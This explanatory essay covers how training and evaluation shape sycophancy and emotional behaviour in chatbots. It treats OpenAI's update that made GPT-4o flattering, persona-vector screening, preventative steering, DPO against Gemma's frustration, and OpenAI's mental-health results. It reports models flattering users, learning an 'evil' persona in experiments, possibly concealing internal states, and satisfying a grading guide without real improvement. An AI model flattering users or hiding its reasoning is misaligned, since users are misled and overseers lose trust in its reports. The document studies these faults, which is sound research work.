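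OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in the weight of a signal can reverse what training favors. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above an agreeable one, while user feedback scores the agreeable reply 2 points higher. If feedback has weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest reply's advantage is

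(1 − w)·1 − w·2 = 1 − 3w

In a made-up example, the honest reply leads by 0.4 points when the weight on the thumbs signal, w, is 0.2. When w is 0.4, the honest reply trails by 0.2 points, and training starts to make the model more agreeable. OpenAI's account doesn't include an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fault that signal caused.

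The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Users also liked it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users. But that test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it had the same bias as the new training signal. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call." It has since promised to let problems of this kind block a release, even when test results are good.

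### Screening the training data

A developer can also look for harmful examples before training on them. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed doing this with persona vectors, the kind of direction that Zeng and colleagues later extracted for clinician traits. The model first writes its own reply to each prompt in the training data. The developer then calculates

shift = projection of the training reply − projection of the model's own reply

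A large average shift along a sycophancy vector is a warning that the data will make the model more sycophantic. The developer can remove the replies with the largest shifts.

The subtraction matters for emotional conversations because a sad subject can raise a reply's projection. Suppose a training reply about a bereavement has a projection of 6 and one about a kitchen renovation has a projection of 3. If the model's own replies would have had projections of 5 and 2, both shifts are 1.

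Screening can catch training data that would worsen a fault, but it may miss data that keeps an existing fault in place. If the model already agrees too readily, its own replies will also have high projections, so equally sycophantic training replies will show no shift.

### Adding the fault during training

Preventative steering lets a developer train on imperfect data without filtering any of it out. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the vector as a constant "dose" of the trait, which reduces the pressure to build the trait into the weights.

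Suppose a model's replies have a projection of 3 along a sycophancy direction, and the replies in the training data correspond to 8. Training changes the model's own projection, p, until the total matches the data. If the developer's vector adds s, training stops when p + s = 8, so

p = 8 − s

Without the vector, the model's sycophancy rises from 3 to 8. If s is 5, it stays at 3. If s is 7, it falls to 1.

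*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) found much the same pattern in a real model. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on replies that showed an "evil" persona and had a model judge score the results from 0 to 100. After training on moderately evil data, the model scored 34.3 without preventative steering and 1.3 with it. After training on intensely evil data, the scores were 91.7 and 33.3. Steering also worked on a model that had already learned the trait, which scored 61 points lower than it did after the same training without steering.

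Adding a random vector of the same size as the trait vector left 98% of the trait in place. This suggests that the model hadn't just learned to be evil only when it detected something unusual in its activations, because then any vector should have protected it. The researchers also found that ordinary training pushed the activations toward the trait, and that adding the trait vector reversed the push.

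However, this reversal is only part of the explanation, because steering still gave some protection when the researchers removed that part of the push. They also found that the vector can make the training replies harder for the model to predict, which doesn't fit the idea that it simply supplies what the model needs to fit the data. In the example above, this would happen if s were more than 10, because the total would then overshoot 8 by more than the model originally fell short of it.

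Steering against a harmful trait can also keep the model from learning harmless or good ones. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil replies in capital letters, a harmless habit that a good method should let the model learn. Without steering, 99.4% of the model's text was in capitals, compared with 50.8% with it. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil and most of the capitals. Similarly, if the training conversations are both kind and too agreeable, steering against the agreeableness might keep the model from learning the kindness.

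The results are weaker for sycophancy itself. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic data, which raised sycophancy to at least 89%. With the strongest steering they tried, sycophancy was 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 76.4% in Qwen2.5-14B.

Steering also changed how the models handled dangerous requests. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering against sycophancy raised compliance with one set of unsafe prompts from 42% to 59%, while the success rate of attacks from another set stayed at 48%. In the same model, a vector for hallucination, or making things up, cut successful attacks from 91.2% to 6.3%, even though the model still hallucinated 70% of the time. General knowledge scores barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes. Each result comes from a single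 training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A developer without access to activations can use inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction such as "agree with whatever the user says" during training and drops it afterward. In tests by Grant and colleagues, a single fixed instruction held sycophancy to an average of 5.6 out of 100, compared with 94.1 without it. Rotating among three instructions was much less effective, at 41.1. Inoculation also did little to reduce a trait the model already had, so it is more useful before training on doubtful data than after releasing a sycophantic model.

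### Training against distressed replies

Some models depart from their usual character more obviously. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks, including number puzzles with no solution, and kept telling them their answers were wrong. In one reply, Gemma wrote, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." A model judge scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, Gemma 27B scored 5 or higher more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 1% for models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families.

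To find out where the frustration came from, the researchers cut replies off before any frustration appeared and had models continue them from the opening words. Gemma's continuations were highly frustrated 2% of the time before post-training and 6% after it. Continuations from Qwen and OLMo, two other open model families, were never highly frustrated after post-training. Gemma's post-training seems to have strengthened a tendency that other developers' training removed, although the researchers couldn't identify which step was responsible.

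They corrected it with direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. Each of their 280 pairs contained a frustrated reply and a calm reply to the same puzzle. To get the calm ones, they reassured Gemma in the prompt, kept only its calmest replies, and deleted the reassurance. DPO then adjusts the weights to increase

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(C − F))

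where C is how much training has raised the log probability of the calm reply, F is the same for the frustrated reply, and β is a constant. The model can increase P by making the calm reply more likely, the frustrated one less likely, or both.

After training, the average share of highly frustrated replies fell from 35% to 0.3%. The training pairs contained only number puzzles, but the improvement extended to ordinary text questions and to angry or sarcastic users. Scores in mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't fall.

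Fine-tuning Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies didn't work, perhaps because the replies never showed the model what to avoid. But imitation can help with different examples. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) used 6,000 correct, calmly worded solutions to math problems and 1,500 episodes in which the model found and fixed a planted error. This reduced the rise in frustration after rejection by 1.78 points. Gemma may have lacked practice at recovering from mistakes. When Soligo and colleagues started the DPO-trained Gemma partway through a breakdown, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

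A model could also learn to hide frustration while still computing something like it. Soligo and colleagues found evidence against this in Gemma. Training only layers 40 onward did little, while training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer, so the change wasn't limited to the final choice of words. Internal measures of negative emotion also fell. Soligo and colleagues warn that a more capable model might be better at concealment, and they doubt that showing no emotion at all is the right target.

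The trigger in these tests was rejection, and the users weren't in distress. So we don't know whether the corrected Gemma would be steadier with a grieving user or just more distant.

### Examples of warm disagreement

Training against a fault doesn't necessarily teach a model what to do instead. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models made more factual errors. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They call it an open question whether this would preserve both qualities. Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar recommendation, using a trusted advisor as the example to imitate.

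OpenAI did something close to this in its work on sensitive conversations, when it had clinicians write ideal replies to mental health messages. In one example of the resulting behavior, a terrified user says that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model's reply acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft can do this, and suggests ways to calm down and people to contact. But OpenAI doesn't report what effect the clinicians' replies had by themselves, so this isn't a test of the proposal.

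The paired replies by Pulipaka and colleagues, which share a sympathetic opening but reach different conclusions, would be good training data for DPO. In the DPO formula, the shared opening adds the same amount to C and F and cancels out. Training would therefore directly target only the conclusion, though it could still affect the sympathy through the weights that both parts share. Fifty of these pairs exist, and 280 pairs were enough for Gemma. A developer would need to add pairs in which the user is right, or the model might learn to disagree with everyone.

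*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains Gemma to respond to repeated rejection with the original model's clean replies, edited to fit the tone. A developer could similarly use a model's answer to a calm user as the training target for its answer to an upset user. The calm answer would need editing, since one that suits someone idly curious about divorce law could sound heartless to someone whose husband has just left.

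### A gloomier Claude

Training can also overcorrect. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same emotion vectors to compare Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training, taking readings just before each reply. Overall, post-training moved the model toward less pleasant and less energetic emotions. It raised the readings for "brooding," "reflective," "vulnerable," "gloomy" and "sad." It lowered them for "playful," "exuberant" and "enthusiastic," but also for "spiteful" and "obstinate."

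The researchers used both neutral questions and emotionally charged messages, and the changes on the two sets had a correlation of 0.90, so the emotions that rose most with charged messages also tended to rise most with neutral ones. The changes were somewhat larger with charged messages, but post-training seems to have shifted the model's readings in general, not only where a user was upset or seeking praise.

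The same shift can improve one reply and do little for another. When an isolated user asked Claude never to suggest spending less time together, the version before post-training expressed concern but also spoke of "maintaining our special connection." The post-trained version dropped that phrase and called the isolation a warning sign. When another user called Claude basically perfect, the earlier version thanked them and said it had limitations and flaws, while the post-trained version said the praise made it "a bit uncomfortable." Both versions rejected the flattery, so expressing discomfort made the reply no more honest and might have made a friendly user feel rebuked.

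This suggests overcorrection but doesn't prove it. The researchers compared only the start and end of post-training, so they can't say which part caused the shift or whether that part was meant to reduce sycophancy. A higher "gloomy" reading also doesn't mean that users get gloomier or worse advice. A developer could check for overcorrection by scoring ordinary conversations for warmth before and after training against sycophancy.

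Sofroniew and colleagues warn against simply penalizing emotional language. A model trained that way might fail to respond to something alarming, or might learn to conceal what it is computing, which could lead to other kinds of dishonesty. They suggest that including more examples of people handling emotions well in the pretraining text may be more robust.

### OpenAI's changes for sensitive conversations

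When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, OpenAI reported that it gave over 25% fewer "non-ideal" replies in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. That October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 using guides that it wrote and outside clinicians reviewed. The guides describe good and bad replies to users with delusions, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

The table shows OpenAI's published results. The first two columns of results compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, and the last compares it with GPT-4o.

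| Subject | Drop in bad replies, ordinary use | Good replies, automated test | Drop in bad replies, clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

In the automated tests, bad replies fell by 89% for psychosis and mania (from 73% to 8% of replies), 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians saw a smaller improvement in all three areas. This is odd, because they compared the update with GPT-4o, which OpenAI says was worse than the August GPT-5, the baseline in the automated tests. The two evaluations used different conversations, which may explain the gap. But OpenAI also used its guides both to train the model and to score it automatically, and a model can learn to satisfy a guide without improving as much in clinicians'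 judgment.

The clinicians also disagreed among themselves. They reached the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time. If good and bad replies were equally common, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, this agreement would be

(0.71 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42

at the low end and 0.54 at the high end.

Training only partly explains the drop in ordinary use. Around the same time, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, began sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks. Sensitive conversations are rare, which makes them hard to count. The company estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and it warns that small differences in method can greatly change its figures.

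These efforts concentrate on emergencies and unhealthy attachment. OpenAI has also developed "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risk that builds over time, but so far they cover only self-harm and harm to others. A woman who wrongly blames herself for a fight with her husband would probably not be counted in any of these numbers.

### Care and honesty in the 2026 Model Spec

In October 2025 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, to make clear that models should support users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be related to distress. A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganized the document around five values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core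 Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

The most relevant passage, quoted at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticizes both a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a user "really" wants. If a user might regret sending an angry email, for example, the model can bring this up and help them think it over, but the decision remains theirs. By that standard, a chatbot should ask the woman about the word "again" in her story and still help with the apology if she wants to send one.

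Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. This is a serious weakness for emotional conversations, where even psychiatrists disagree about what a good reply is. He also regrets that OpenAI removed passages about kindness and loving humanity, treating them as mere matters of style. If OpenAI trains its models on the new text, it would be worth checking whether they become colder.

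Models' dispositions may not have changed much yet. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI says its current models don't fully meet the new Model Spec and that it is exploring training methods to help them absorb the Spec's principles.
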